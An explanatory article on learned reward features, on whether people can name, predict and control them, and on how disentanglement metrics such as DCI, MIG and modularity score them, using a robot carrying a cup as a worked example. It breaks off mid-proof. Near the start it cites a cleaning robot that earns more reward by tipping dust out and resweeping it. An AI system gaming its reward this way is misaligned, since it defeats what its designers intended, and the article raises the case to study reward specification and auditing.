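# Measuring whether learned reward features are meaningful to people, and what the existing metrics miss

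## Reward features and what people must do with them

A reward function assigns a number to each situation an artificial intelligence (AI) system can reach, or to each output it can produce. In reinforcement learning, developers train the system to make this number as large as possible, so the reward function largely determines how the system behaves. It is often a weighted sum of reward features, which are measured quantities such as a robot's distance from a person or the helpfulness of a chatbot's answer. Developers once wrote most of these features by hand. Neural networks now learn many of them from data, and a learned feature may not measure anything a person would recognise. Researchers have devised numerical scores for judging learned features. How useful a good score is depends on whether people are using the features to build a reward function or to check one that somebody else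 built.

### Learning a reward as a weighted sum

Writing a good reward function by hand is hard. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) repeat a standard example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for the amount of dust it collects, so it can earn more by tipping the dust out and sweeping it up again. Shi and Knox (2026) point out in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* that even experts mostly arrive at their reward functions by trial and error.

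People who cannot write down what they want can often show it, or recognise it when they see it, and so developers fit the reward function to human input. The input may be demonstrations. A person guides a robot arm through the task, and an algorithm searches for a reward under which the demonstrated paths score well against the alternatives. For language models the input is more often comparisons, in which a person sees two answers and picks the better one. The usual statistical model for such choices, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the chance that a person prefers A to B as

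P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))).

People are equally likely to choose either of two options with equal rewards, and nearly certain to choose the higher-reward option when the gap is wide. Training adjusts R to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

A few examples fit many different rewards. Suppose someone steers a cup around a laptop. They may want to protect the laptop, but they may also just like curved paths, as Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, observe. A short list of features narrows the possibilities. In the notation of Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, the reward in a state s is then

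R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s),

where each φ is a feature and each w is its weight. The reward for a whole movement is the total over its moments. The sign of a weight says whether more of the feature is good or bad, and its size says how much the feature counts. Sizes are comparable only if the features share a scale: measuring height in centimetres instead of metres divides its weight by a hundred and leaves the reward as it was. Doubling every weight at once also changes nothing about which option wins.

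Shi and Knox keep the sum linear because it is easy to compute with and to interpret, so the features have to capture whatever is complicated about the task. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, make a similar case for language models. Everybody shares the same features, and each person has their own weights. In a test with simulated raters, the system could fit a rater's weights from as few as 30 comparisons. They expect the linear form to make each feature's contribution easier to interpret, though they note that the features themselves can be arbitrarily complex functions of the text. Most of the difficulty of interpreting the reward therefore remains, since a reader who cannot tell what φ₁ measures learns little from its weight.

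### Where the features come from

Designers can write features by hand. For example, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues define their ground-truth laptop feature as 0.3 metres minus the horizontal distance between the robot's hand and the laptop, or zero if the hand is more than 0.3 metres away. But no designer can list in advance everything a user might care about.

A person can also teach a feature, for instance by moving the arm outward from above the laptop while a network learns a quantity that decreases along the path. Other features come from networks that learn without labels. Such a network might be trained to rebuild a camera image from a few numbers, which then serve as features. Barreto and colleagues learn features from people's comparisons, without anyone specifying what each feature should measure.

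For language models, developers sometimes train reward features on named concepts. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses ten concepts, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, with labels supplied by a language model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extracts features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal activity as a few active features out of many. A language model then reads the passages that activate each feature and describes the feature.

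People name hand-written, taught and concept-trained features before creating them, and then have to check whether each feature matches its name. All other features are created without names, so someone has to find a name for each one afterwards.

### A robot carrying a cup

A common test case in this literature is a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee across a table. This example uses two properties of the scene, the cup's distance from a laptop (z₁) and its height above the table (z₂). Researchers call such properties factors. They vary in the real world, but an experimenter knows their exact values only in test settings. If the user wants the cup far from the laptop and low over the table, and cares twice as much about distance as about height, the reward they want is R = 2z₁ − z₂.

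A representation is the whole set of features that a system computes from an input. The most convenient one for this user has a feature for each factor, φ₁ = z₁ and φ₂ = z₂, with weights 2 and −1. Now take a representation in which both features mix the factors, one being the sum z₁ + z₂ and the other the difference z₁ − z₂. With weights 0.5 and 1.5 it yields exactly the same reward, as two positions of the cup illustrate (distances in tenths of a metre):

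| Distance z₁ | Height z₂ | Sum feature | Difference feature | 2z₁ − z₂ | 0.5 × sum + 1.5 × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

A robot trained on either version has the same incentives everywhere, and no comparison between two paths could reveal which version it has. But the versions differ for the person who has to work with them. In the mixed version both weights are positive, so the weights don't show that height is bad. To make distance count for 3 instead of 2, the user changes one number if the features are separate, but must raise both weights by 0.5 if they are mixed. If they raise only the weight of the difference feature, from 1.5 to 2.5, they get 3z₁ − 2z₂, which also doubles the penalty on height.

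The version with a separate feature for each factor is called disentangled, and the mixed version is called entangled. Networks do learn entangled features. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) asked people to think aloud while they turned dials, one per feature, that altered a picture of a simple shape. With one learned representation, a participant noticed that "dials 1 and 2 are moving the object in the diagonal way", because each dial changed both horizontal and vertical position. The participant found this confusing and resorted to trial and error.

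### Four senses of "meaningful"

Calling a feature meaningful to people may mean that a person can name it. This is a fairly weak claim, because an accurate name can still fail to distinguish the feature from others. Jordan F. (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 sparse-autoencoder features that people had annotated and found that 82.1% shared their label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features.

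One can instead test whether a person can predict the feature's value, for example by showing them the cup in some position and asking whether the feature is high. A more active test is whether they can deliberately change the feature and get the result they wanted, without unexpected changes elsewhere.

Finally, a feature's name may not hold in new situations. Everyone might call a feature "distance from the laptop" when it really measures distance from the spot where the laptop stood during training. People could name, predict and control it without error until somebody moved the laptop. To guard against this, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues included a test with the laptop somewhere it had not been in training. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a real failure of this kind in a language model. One neuron seemed to encode song titles in one collection of text and something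 different in each of two others.

A feature can pass one of these tests and fail another. Ross and colleagues generated curves by adding a sine wave to a straight line, so five factors determine each curve: slope, intercept, amplitude, frequency and phase. One representation used these factors as its features. Another came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and reconstructs the input from them. Its features badly entangled the factors. Some online participants saw a curve, along with examples to help them, and judged whether a given feature was low, medium or high. Surprisingly, they were right 81% of the time about the autoencoder's features and only 65% of the time about the true factors. Other participants got a slider for each feature and had to make one curve match another. They succeeded in 34% of attempts with the autoencoder's features and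 83% with the true factors.

Each task had only 15 participants. The gap in the slider task clears the strict significance threshold that Ross and colleagues set for their many tests, but the reversal in the guessing task does not. They attribute the reversal to the pictures. The autoencoder's example curves varied so little that participants could sometimes match them by eye, so they could predict features that they could rarely control. Phase, one of the true factors, was hard to read because a wave with a phase near zero looks almost the same as one shifted by a full cycle.

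### Specifying and auditing

Specifying a reward means choosing features and weights that produce the behaviour the person wants. In Shi and Knox's procedure for non-experts, the person describes the task in ordinary language and is repeatedly asked why each objective matters. For a car journey, the reason to "avoid traffic" is to save time, and trip duration in seconds is a measurable stand-in for that. The person then chooses between pairs of outcomes, and each choice rules out some of the remaining combinations of weights.

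Clear features do not make this easy by themselves. Merker and colleagues had 12 people teach a simulated coffee-carrying robot by comparing pairs of movements. All the features were hand-written and had plain meanings. The robot recovered the intended reward significantly better when its questions came with a message naming the feature it was uncertain about, which is some evidence that named features help people give useful input. But people can know what a feature measures without knowing how much weight they want on it. One participant was not "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others.

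Auditing means examining a given reward to find where it departs from what someone wanted. The two-feature cup reward gives sensible weights to distance and height, but it has no feature for tilt, so nothing in it stops the robot from tipping the coffee out on the way. An auditor may well approve this reward, because the features it lists are correct and the fault is a missing one.

Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, consider the simplest way to help an auditor, which is to show all the features and weights. They expect this to work poorly if there are too many features to hold in mind or if the features are uninterpretable. Even a reader who understands every feature and weight may be unable to work out what behaviour the reward leads to. They therefore propose testing understanding both by asking people which features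 matter and how much, and by asking them to pick or demonstrate the movement that the reward ranks best. Someone could answer the questions about weights well and still do badly on the movement test.

The two jobs also involve different senses of "meaningful". A person specifying a reward needs control most, because they change weights and expect particular results. An auditor relies more on prediction and on feature names that stay accurate in new situations, because training pushes a system toward whatever scores highest, including situations where nobody checked the feature.

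### From a score to a person's ability

When the aim is a reward that people can work with, the argument for scoring features has four steps, and each can fail while the others hold.

1. A high score means that the features recover the factors. Disentanglement scores compare learned features with factors that the experimenters already know, usually because they generated the data themselves. On real data there is nothing to compare with, and a developer has to trust that a method which scored well on artificial data does as well elsewhere.

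2. Recovered factors are ones that people understand. Ross and colleagues note that the field presumes this. The 2024 survey by Bobu, Peng and colleagues holds that explainability comes "almost for free" once a simple linear formula can recover the human's representation from the robot's. The mixed cup features meet that condition perfectly: half their sum is the distance and half their difference is the height. A person looking at the raw features gains nothing from this until someone applies the formula, and the survey does add that people must be able to understand the translated result.

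3. People who understand the features can specify the reward they want. Zhang and colleagues present editing a feature's weight as a way to adjust a reward model to changed preferences. In their case study they altered the weights of safety-related features and measured how the scores moved, which they did in the expected direction. This tests whether an edit does its job. It leaves open whether users would choose the right edits.

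4. They can also find faults in a reward they are given. *IR³* (2026) turns a learned reward into what it calls an "auditing scorecard" of sparse-autoencoder features, and Laguna and colleagues describe their concept-based model as a step toward auditable rewards. The experiments of Laguna and colleagues measured how accurately the model predicted concept labels and preferences. An auditor needs something further, which is to look at the concepts and weights of a faulty reward and notice the fault.

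## How disentanglement is scored

To score a representation for disentanglement, researchers use test data with known factors, such as pictures of an object rendered at chosen angles and in chosen colours. They run the data through a trained network, collect the features, and calculate how closely the features match the factors. What counts as a close match depends on the metric.

### Modularity, compactness and explicitness

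Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, distinguish three properties of a representation. It is modular if each feature carries information about at most one factor. It is compact if each factor sits in one feature or only a few. It is explicit if a simple formula, such as a weighted sum, recovers the factors from the features. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, independently arrived at almost the same list, but they call the properties disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, so in their work "disentanglement" means modularity alone. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) still uses their division.

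A small version of the cup example shows how a representation can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose the cup's distance from the laptop and its height above the table vary independently, and each is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4.

| Features | Modular | Compact | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| distance; height | yes | yes | yes |
| distance; distance again; height | yes | no | yes |
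| distance + height; distance − height | no | no | yes |
| 10 × distance + height | no | yes | no |
| distance only | yes | for distance | no |

The feature 10 × distance + height encodes both factors in one number, so 34 means distance 3 and height 4. Each factor is encoded in a single feature, but both share the same one, and no weighted sum can extract the height from it.

The properties are not completely independent. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Measuring Disentanglement* that perfect modularity guarantees perfect compactness when there are as many features as factors and the features cover every factor. Perfect compactness does not guarantee perfect modularity, because one feature could hold two factors while another holds nothing.

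Training can also push the properties in opposite directions. Ridgeway and Mozer measured several β-VAEs, autoencoders with an adjustable penalty, β. A larger β encourages the features to be statistically independent but also limits how much information they hold. On pictures of video-game characters, raising β improved modularity but reduced explicitness, a loss that anyone tracking modularity alone would have missed.

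Researchers disagree about whether compactness is desirable. Ridgeway and Mozer leave it out of their definition of disentanglement. Their example is the orientation of an object. As a single number, 359 degrees is far from 1 degree, although the two orientations look nearly the same. Using the sine and cosine of the angle avoids the jump but requires two features. Carbonneau and colleagues agree that modularity matters more in practice, since properties such as a speaker's voice or the lighting in a photograph have too many parts to represent with one number.

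The case for compactness is stronger when people have to read a reward. If a representation contains distance twice, a reward could give the copies weights of 5 and −3. The net weight on distance is 2, but a reader who looked only at the −3 would conclude that the reward discourages distance. Ridgeway and Mozer grant that compactness makes a representation easier to interpret.

### Three families of metrics

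Carbonneau and colleagues sort about a dozen disentanglement metrics into three families. Researchers compute intervention-based metrics by holding a factor fixed and checking which features stay constant. For predictor-based metrics, they train a model to predict the factors from the features, then examine the model and its errors. For information-based metrics, they estimate how much information each feature carries about each factor.

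The BetaVAE score is an intervention-based metric from the paper that introduced the β-VAE. Researchers choose a factor, say height, and generate pairs of pictures that share the same height while everything else varies. They take the absolute difference between the two pictures' features and average it over many pairs. In a disentangled representation, the average is zero for the height feature and positive for the rest. They repeat this many times for every factor, then train a linear classifier to predict the fixed factor from each average. The classifier's accuracy is the score.

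*Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) found that this classifier can be right every time even if the features miss a factor entirely. It only has to learn that when no feature stays constant, the fixed factor must be the missing one. In the paper's example, a β-VAE captured the horizontal position, vertical position and size of simple shapes but ignored their orientation, and it still scored 100%.

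Their replacement, the FactorVAE score, uses a stricter classifier. Researchers again hold a factor fixed, but they divide each feature by its standard deviation over the whole dataset and record only which feature varies least. The classifier then picks the factor that was most often fixed when that feature varied least. The distance-only cup scores 100% on BetaVAE, because its feature stays constant when distance is fixed and varies when height is fixed. But it scores 50% on FactorVAE, which is chance, because its only feature always varies least and the classifier therefore always gives the same answer.

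### DCI

The best-known predictor-based metric is DCI, which separately scores Eastwood and Williams's three properties: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. The calculation has four steps.

1. Train the network on data with known factors and compute its features for every example.
2. For each factor, train a model that predicts the factor from all the features.
3. Work out how heavily each model relies on each feature. These importances form a matrix, in which aᵢⱼ is the importance of feature i for predicting factor j.
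4. Score the rows of the matrix, its columns, and the models' errors.

A row shows which factors a feature helps to predict. Dividing each importance by the row's total gives shares Pᵢⱼ that add up to 1. With K factors, the disentanglement score of feature i is

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ,

where a share of zero contributes nothing. The sum is the negative of the row's entropy, a measure of how evenly the shares are spread. Dᵢ is 1 if the feature matters for a single factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score is an average in which each feature counts in proportion to its total importance, so "dead" features that predict nothing have almost no effect.

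A column shows which features carry a factor. Dividing each importance by the column's total gives shares Qᵢⱼ. With L features, the completeness of factor j is

Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Qᵢⱼ log_L Qᵢⱼ,

and the overall score is the plain average over factors. Informativeness is the average prediction error. Eastwood and Williams report the error itself, so lower is better, while later papers often subtract it from 1.

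For the mixed cup, the sum and difference features are equally important for predicting each factor, so disentanglement and completeness are 0 even though the prediction is perfect. For the cup with distance duplicated, each feature helps predict only one factor, so disentanglement is 1. If the model relies equally on the two copies, completeness is 1 − log₃ 2 = 0.37 for distance and 1 for height, which averages to 0.68.

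Whether the model relies equally on both copies depends on the kind of model. Eastwood and Williams used two kinds. The lasso is a linear regression with a penalty that pushes unnecessary weights to zero, and a feature's importance is the size of its weight. A random forest averages many decision trees, and a feature's importance is how often the trees split on it. Carbonneau and colleagues tested both on representations with duplicated features. The lasso dropped the redundant copies, so compactness was perfect. With the random forest, compactness was 0.7 when every factor had two features and 0.4 when every factor had four. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) uses gradient-boosted trees instead, trained on 10,000 examples and tested on 5,000.

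The choice of predictor also affects the scores of learned features. Eastwood and Williams rendered 200,000 pictures of a teapot, varying five factors: two viewing angles and the amounts of red, green and blue. A plain variational autoencoder (a β-VAE with β set to 1) learned ten features from the pictures. With the lasso, these features scored 0.67 for disentanglement and 0.62 for completeness, with a prediction error of 0.37. With the random forest, they scored 0.86 and 0.75, with an error of 0.09. DCI scores therefore depend on both the representation and the kind of predictor, so two papers' scores are comparable only if their predictors match.

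With the random forest, a β-VAE scored at least 0.90 for completeness on each colour but only 0.28 on the horizontal angle of view. Eastwood and Williams had expected something like this, because a full circle does not fit easily onto a single feature. They found several features that resembled sines and cosines of the angle.

*Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (2017) introduced Separated Attribute Predictability (SAP), a simpler metric related to DCI. Researchers predict each factor from one feature at a time, usually with a linear regression. For each factor, they subtract the second-best feature's prediction score from the best feature's, then average these gaps over the factors. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) explains that SAP measures completeness. The score does not check whether the most predictive feature also carries another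 factor.

### Mutual information gap

Mutual information is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The cup's distance has four equally likely values, so its uncertainty, or entropy H, is 2 bits. A feature equal to the distance removes all of that uncertainty, so its mutual information with the distance is 2 bits.

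The sum of distance and height is less informative. A sum of 2 means that both factors are 1, but a sum of 5 is compatible with any distance. On average, a person who knows the sum still has 1.34 bits of uncertainty about the distance, so the mutual information is 2 − 1.34 = 0.66 bits. The mutual information is also 0.66 bits between the sum and the height, and between the difference and either factor.

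Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, built the mutual information gap (MIG) from these quantities. For each factor, they find the feature with the most information about it and subtract the information in the runner-up. Dividing by the factor's entropy puts every factor on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score is the average:

MIG = (1/K) Σⱼ [I(best feature; zⱼ) − I(second-best feature; zⱼ)] / H(zⱼ).

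MIG subtracts the second-best feature's information about a factor from the best feature's, rather than using the best feature's alone, to guard against two problems. The gap is small when features mix the factors, because several features then hold a fair amount of information about the same factor, and it is also small when a second feature repeats the first. MIG therefore mainly measures compactness. A feature that fully carried two factors could be the best feature for both without lowering the score, provided that no other feature held nearly as much information about either.

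### The modularity and explicitness scores

Ridgeway and Mozer use mutual information in the other direction, starting from the feature. For each feature they find the factor it is most informative about and compare the remaining factors with that one:

modularityᵢ = 1 − Σ I(φᵢ; other factor)² / [(K − 1) × I(φᵢ; best factor)²].

The sum runs over all factors except the best. A feature that carries information about a single factor scores 1, and a feature equally informative about all of them scores 0. The score for the whole representation is the average over features. Because the formula squares the quantities, it penalizes moderate mixing only lightly. With two factors, a feature that has 2 bits about one and 1 bit about the other scores 0.75. DCI would give a feature with importances in the same two-to-one ratio only 0.08.

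To measure explicitness, Ridgeway and Mozer assume that factors have discrete values and train a logistic regression for each value of each factor, for instance to tell distance 2 from all other distances. A logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. They score each classifier by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random example with that value above a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Explicitness is the average AUC over all values and factors. Carbonneau and colleagues rescale it so that guessing scores 0.

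### Four representations compared

The table compares the scores using the cup example. In the second column, each pair of numbers gives one feature's mutual information with distance and with height, in bits. The last column shows 1 minus DCI's informativeness with a linear predictor, so higher is better.

| Representation | Information about distance, height | MIG | Modularity | Explicitness | DCI informativeness |
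|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 2, 0 / 0, 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Mixed | 0.66, 0.66 / 0.66, 0.66 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Distance duplicated | 2, 0 / 2, 0 / 0, 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Height missing | 2, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

When the features are separate, the most informative feature for each factor carries 2 bits about it and the second most informative carries none, so both gaps are 2/2 = 1. MIG is 0 when the features are mixed, because the top two features are tied for both factors.

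When distance is duplicated, its two copies tie, so the gap for distance is (2 − 2)/2 = 0. The gap for height is 1, and the average is 0.5. When height is missing, the gap for distance is 1 (counting the absent second feature as zero) and the gap for height is 0, so the average is again 0.5. Modularity is 1 in both cases because no feature carries information about more than one factor. SAP gives the same four results as MIG.

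A person can build the reward 2z₁ − z₂ from the duplicated features, with some care about the two distance weights, but not from the distance feature alone, because no weight on distance will make the robot keep the cup low. MIG and modularity do not distinguish duplicating a feature, which is harmless here, from omitting one that the reward needs. Ridgeway and Mozer warn that modularity does not show whether a representation covers every factor, and they rely on explicitness for that.

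Explicitness does separate the two cases, at 0.83 against 0.67. Even a perfect representation gets only 0.83 because a weighted sum can single out the extreme distances, 1 and 4, without error, but not the middle ones. For example, any weighted sum that ranks 2 above both 3 and 4 also ranks 1 above 2. The best AUC for each middle value is therefore 2/3, and the average of 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 1 is 0.83. Ridgeway and Mozer discuss this limitation in their own examples of four-valued factors laid out along a line. When height is missing, its four classifiers all score 0.5, and averaging 0.83 with 0.5 gives 0.67. DCI's informativeness avoids the problem with middle values because it is based on predicting the number itself, and it separates the two cases more clearly, at 1 against 0.5.

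But explicitness doesn't detect mixing. The separate and mixed representations have identical scores in the last two columns, so only MIG and modularity distinguish the mixed one, which people would find harder to read. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend measuring the properties separately and reporting a result for each factor. In this example, the individual gaps are 0 and 1 when distance is duplicated, and 1 and 0 when height is missing, so they at least show which factor has a problem.

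### A feature that is informative only in company

A harder case is a feature that, by itself, carries no information about any single factor. In an even simpler version of the cup example, the cup is either near or far and either low or high, with all four combinations equally likely. One feature records whether the cup is far. The other is the exclusive-or of the two factors, which is 1 when exactly one of "far" and "high" is true.

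| Far | High | φ₁ (far) | φ₂ (exclusive-or) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Knowing only that φ₂ is 1 reveals nothing about the cup's height or distance, because the cup is equally likely to be near and high or far and low. But φ₁ and φ₂ together determine the height exactly, and the height can't be recovered without φ₂.

φ₁ has 1 bit of mutual information with distance and 0 with height, and φ₂ has 0 with both. MIG is therefore 0.5, as it would be without φ₂. Modularity is undefined for φ₂ because its formula divides zero by zero. In practice, mutual information estimated from a finite sample is slightly above zero, so the score for φ₂ would depend on noise. Explicitness does not help this time, because deleting φ₂ would not change it either. No weighted sum of the two features ranks high cups above low ones better than chance,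 so the average AUC is 1 for distance and 0.5 for height, or 0.75 overall.

A more flexible predictor can use the feature. A decision tree that splits on φ₁ and then on φ₂ recovers the height perfectly, so DCI with a random forest can reach full informativeness. If the forest assigns the two features equal importance for height, completeness is 0.5 and disentanglement is about 0.31. Disentanglement is low because φ₁ is now necessary for both factors.

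Whether a score should give credit for this kind of information is debatable. Ridgeway and Mozer describe a similar toy representation, which holds a full bit of information about a factor, but no linear rule can extract it. They count it as inexplicit because, in their view, explicitness depends on what will use the representation. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, linear extraction is the right standard. In the cup example, φ₂ = 1 means that the cup is high when it is near and low when it is far. A negative weight on φ₂ would discourage height when the cup is near and encourage it when the cup is far, so no choice of weights yields a reward that always prefers a low cup.

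Information theorists call this effect synergy, and *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) uses the exclusive-or as its example. In *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition*, Tokui and Sato (2021) apply the idea to disentanglement by splitting the information about a factor into unique information, which only one feature has; redundant information, which that feature shares with the others; and synergistic information, which appears only when the features are combined. Their analysis suggests that synergy also occurs in trained networks. Chen and colleagues' β-TCVAE, a variant of the β-VAE, disentangled the position and size of simple shapes well, but its features encoded orientation synergistically.

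MIG can also miss redundancy if it is spread over several features. Suppose the four-valued cup has separate features for distance and height, and the sum and difference as well. For each factor the best feature has 2 bits and the runner-up 0.66, so MIG is a respectable 0.67. But the sum, the difference and the height feature together determine the distance without any help from the distance feature. Tokui and Sato's own score, UniBound, compares the best feature with all the others combined:

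UniBound = (1/K) Σⱼ maxᵢ [I(φᵢ; zⱼ) − I(all other features together; zⱼ)]₊ / H(zⱼ),

where the plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. For this cup it is 0. In a similar calculation with five factors, Tokui and Sato added increasingly precise mixed copies to a well-disentangled representation. MIG fell by only about a tenth, while UniBound fell to zero.

The information that several features carry together is hard to estimate, which helps explain why most scores evaluate features one at a time. A common method divides each feature's range into bins and counts the examples in each. With 20 bins per feature, the number Ridgeway and Mozer use, ten features have about ten trillion combinations of bins, and nearly all of them would be empty in any real dataset. Tokui and Sato avoid binning by using networks whose features follow a known probability distribution for each input.

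### DCI-ES: how hard the features are to use

The exclusive-or case shows how much depends on the choice of predictor. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, turn this into a measurement. They train a series of predictors of increasing capacity, for example random forests whose trees are allowed to grow deeper, and plot the prediction error against capacity. Informativeness then depends on the lowest error that any of the predictors reaches. Explicitness, in their narrower sense, depends on how soon the curve gets there:

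E = 1 − (area between the curve and its lowest level) / [½ × (range of capacities) × (baseline error − best possible error)].

E is 1 if the simplest predictor achieves the lowest error, and 0 if the error falls in a straight line from the baseline as capacity grows. There is also a size score, S = K/L, the number of factors divided by the number of features. For the four-valued cup, S is 0.67 when distance is duplicated and 2 when height is missing.

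Eastwood and colleagues tested the extended framework on about a million photographs of a robot arm holding objects, which vary in seven known factors. The table gives some of their scores with neural-network predictors. The researchers made the "mixed factors" by blending the true factors evenly with a linear formula, much like the one that gives the cup's sum and difference features.

| Representation | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness | Explicitness (E) | Size (S) |
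|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed factors | 0.13 | 0.22 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| VAE | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.7 |
| β-VAE | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.7 |
| Raw pixels | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.001 |

The mixed factors have perfect explicitness because the simplest neural-network predictor is linear, which is enough to undo the mixing. With random forests, which split on one feature at a time, their explicitness drops to 0.72. A person who reads features one at a time is arguably more like a random forest than a linear predictor, though the score wasn't designed to model a reader.

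Eastwood and colleagues also tested which scores predict how useful a representation is, using 30 learned representations and 14 artificial tasks. Half of the tasks were to predict a random weighted sum of the factors. With linear predictors, explicitness correlated with performance at 0.96, while disentanglement and completeness correlated much more weakly. The weighted sums have the same form as the rewards in the cup example, so the result suggests that an algorithm fitting a reward benefits from explicit features whether or not they are disentangled. The experiment involved no people, though, and the mixed cup shows that disentanglement matters to a person adjusting the weights by hand.

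Eastwood and colleagues proved that if there are as many features as factors, the predictor is linear, and disentanglement, completeness and informativeness all equal 1, then every feature is one of the factors, up to order and sign (once all are on a common scale). Real representations fall short of this, and the proof does not limit how far a representation that scores 0.9 may be from that ideal.

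### What the scores need

All these scores require examples labelled with the true factors. Beyond that, their demands differ.

| Score | Property it targets | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE, FactorVAE | modularity, loosely | many examples that share the value of one factor |
| DCI | all three, separately | a tuned predictor for each factor |
| SAP | compactness | a simple predictor for each pair of feature and factor |
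| MIG | compactness | estimates of mutual information |
| Modularity score | modularity | estimates of mutual information |
| Explicitness score | explicitness | discrete factor values, with a classifier for each |
| DCI-ES | all three, plus size | a series of predictors and a measure of their capacity |

Carbonneau and colleagues consider DCI with a random forest the best all-round choice, although it was the slowest metric they ran and needs careful tuning. In their tests, most scores stabilized with about 1,000 labelled examples, but the explicitness score needed more.

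Labels are much harder to get outside artificial datasets, so Eastwood and Williams restrict their method to synthetic data. People who label real examples by hand will probably overlook some factors, and the network may have learned features for those. DCI gives such features little weight, but the modularity score counts them like any others. In tests by Carbonneau and colleagues, the modularity score fell as the researchers left more factors unlabelled, although the representation stayed perfect. Correlated factors also reduce modularity. In photographs of fruit, for example, colour depends on the type of fruit, so a feature that tracks the type also carries information about colour.

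The scores also depend on which factors the experimenter chooses. Suppose the experimenter had described the four-valued cup by the sum and difference of distance and height instead of by distance and height. The mixed features would then match the listed factors exactly and get a MIG of 0.51, while the separate features would get 0. (The mixed features fall short of 1 because the sum and difference are always both even or both odd, so each carries some information about the other.) A high score therefore means that the features match the experimenter's list, which may not match how a user thinks about the task. However, the same DCI calculation can be run with a user's own concepts in place of the factors.

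## Why unlabelled data cannot settle which features are right

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no amount of unlabelled data can guarantee that training finds the right features. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, people's preferences between outcomes cannot guarantee this either.

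### What it means to identify the features

A model is identifiable if unlimited observed data would determine its parameters. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) defines this to mean that any two parameter settings that produce the same distribution of observed data must be the same setting. Learned features cannot meet this condition, because a network can list height before distance, or measure in centimetres instead of metres, and still produce the same data. Researchers therefore group settings that differ only in ways they consider harmless. Each group is an equivalence class, and the features are identifiable up to that class if the data determine which group contains the true setting.

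The value of such a guarantee depends on which differences count as harmless. The table shows three common choices for the cup reward 2z₁ − z₂, where z₁ is distance and z₂ is height, both in tenths of a metre.

| What the data leave open | Features that count as correct | Weights for 2z₁ − z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| order and scale | height in centimetres; distance in metres | −0.1 and 20, each for one factor |
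| order, and a separate nonlinear change to each feature | height; distance squared | none reproduce the reward exactly |
| any invertible linear mix | sum; difference | 0.5 and 1.5, neither for one factor |

Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, reserve the word "disentangled" for features that are correct up to order, scale and sign. Squared distance is still easy to read, since it rises whenever the distance does, but it no longer fits a linear reward. The sum and difference still fit a linear reward but are harder to read. Khemakhem and colleagues' weakest guarantee permits nonlinear changes combined with a linear mix, so the features may have both problems.

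### The theorem and its construction

The theorem applies to two or more factors z that vary independently over continuous ranges. For any such factors, infinitely many invertible functions f produce new variables f(z) with the same distribution as z, even though every new variable depends on every factor. In symbols, ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j at almost every point.

The proof builds these functions explicitly. Suppose that the cup's distance and height vary independently and evenly between 0 and 10.

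1. Convert each factor to its percentile. A distance of 8.4 exceeds 84% of all distances, so it becomes 0.84.
2. Convert each percentile to the matching value of a standard normal variable, whose bell curve has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The percentile 0.84 becomes 0.99.
3. Rotate the pair of normal values (a, b). A turn of 45 degrees gives (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2.
4. Reverse step 2 and then step 1, so that the results again lie between 0 and 10.

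| Distance, height | Normal values | After rotation | New features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4, 5.0 | 0.99, 0 | 0.70, 0.70 | 7.6, 7.6 |
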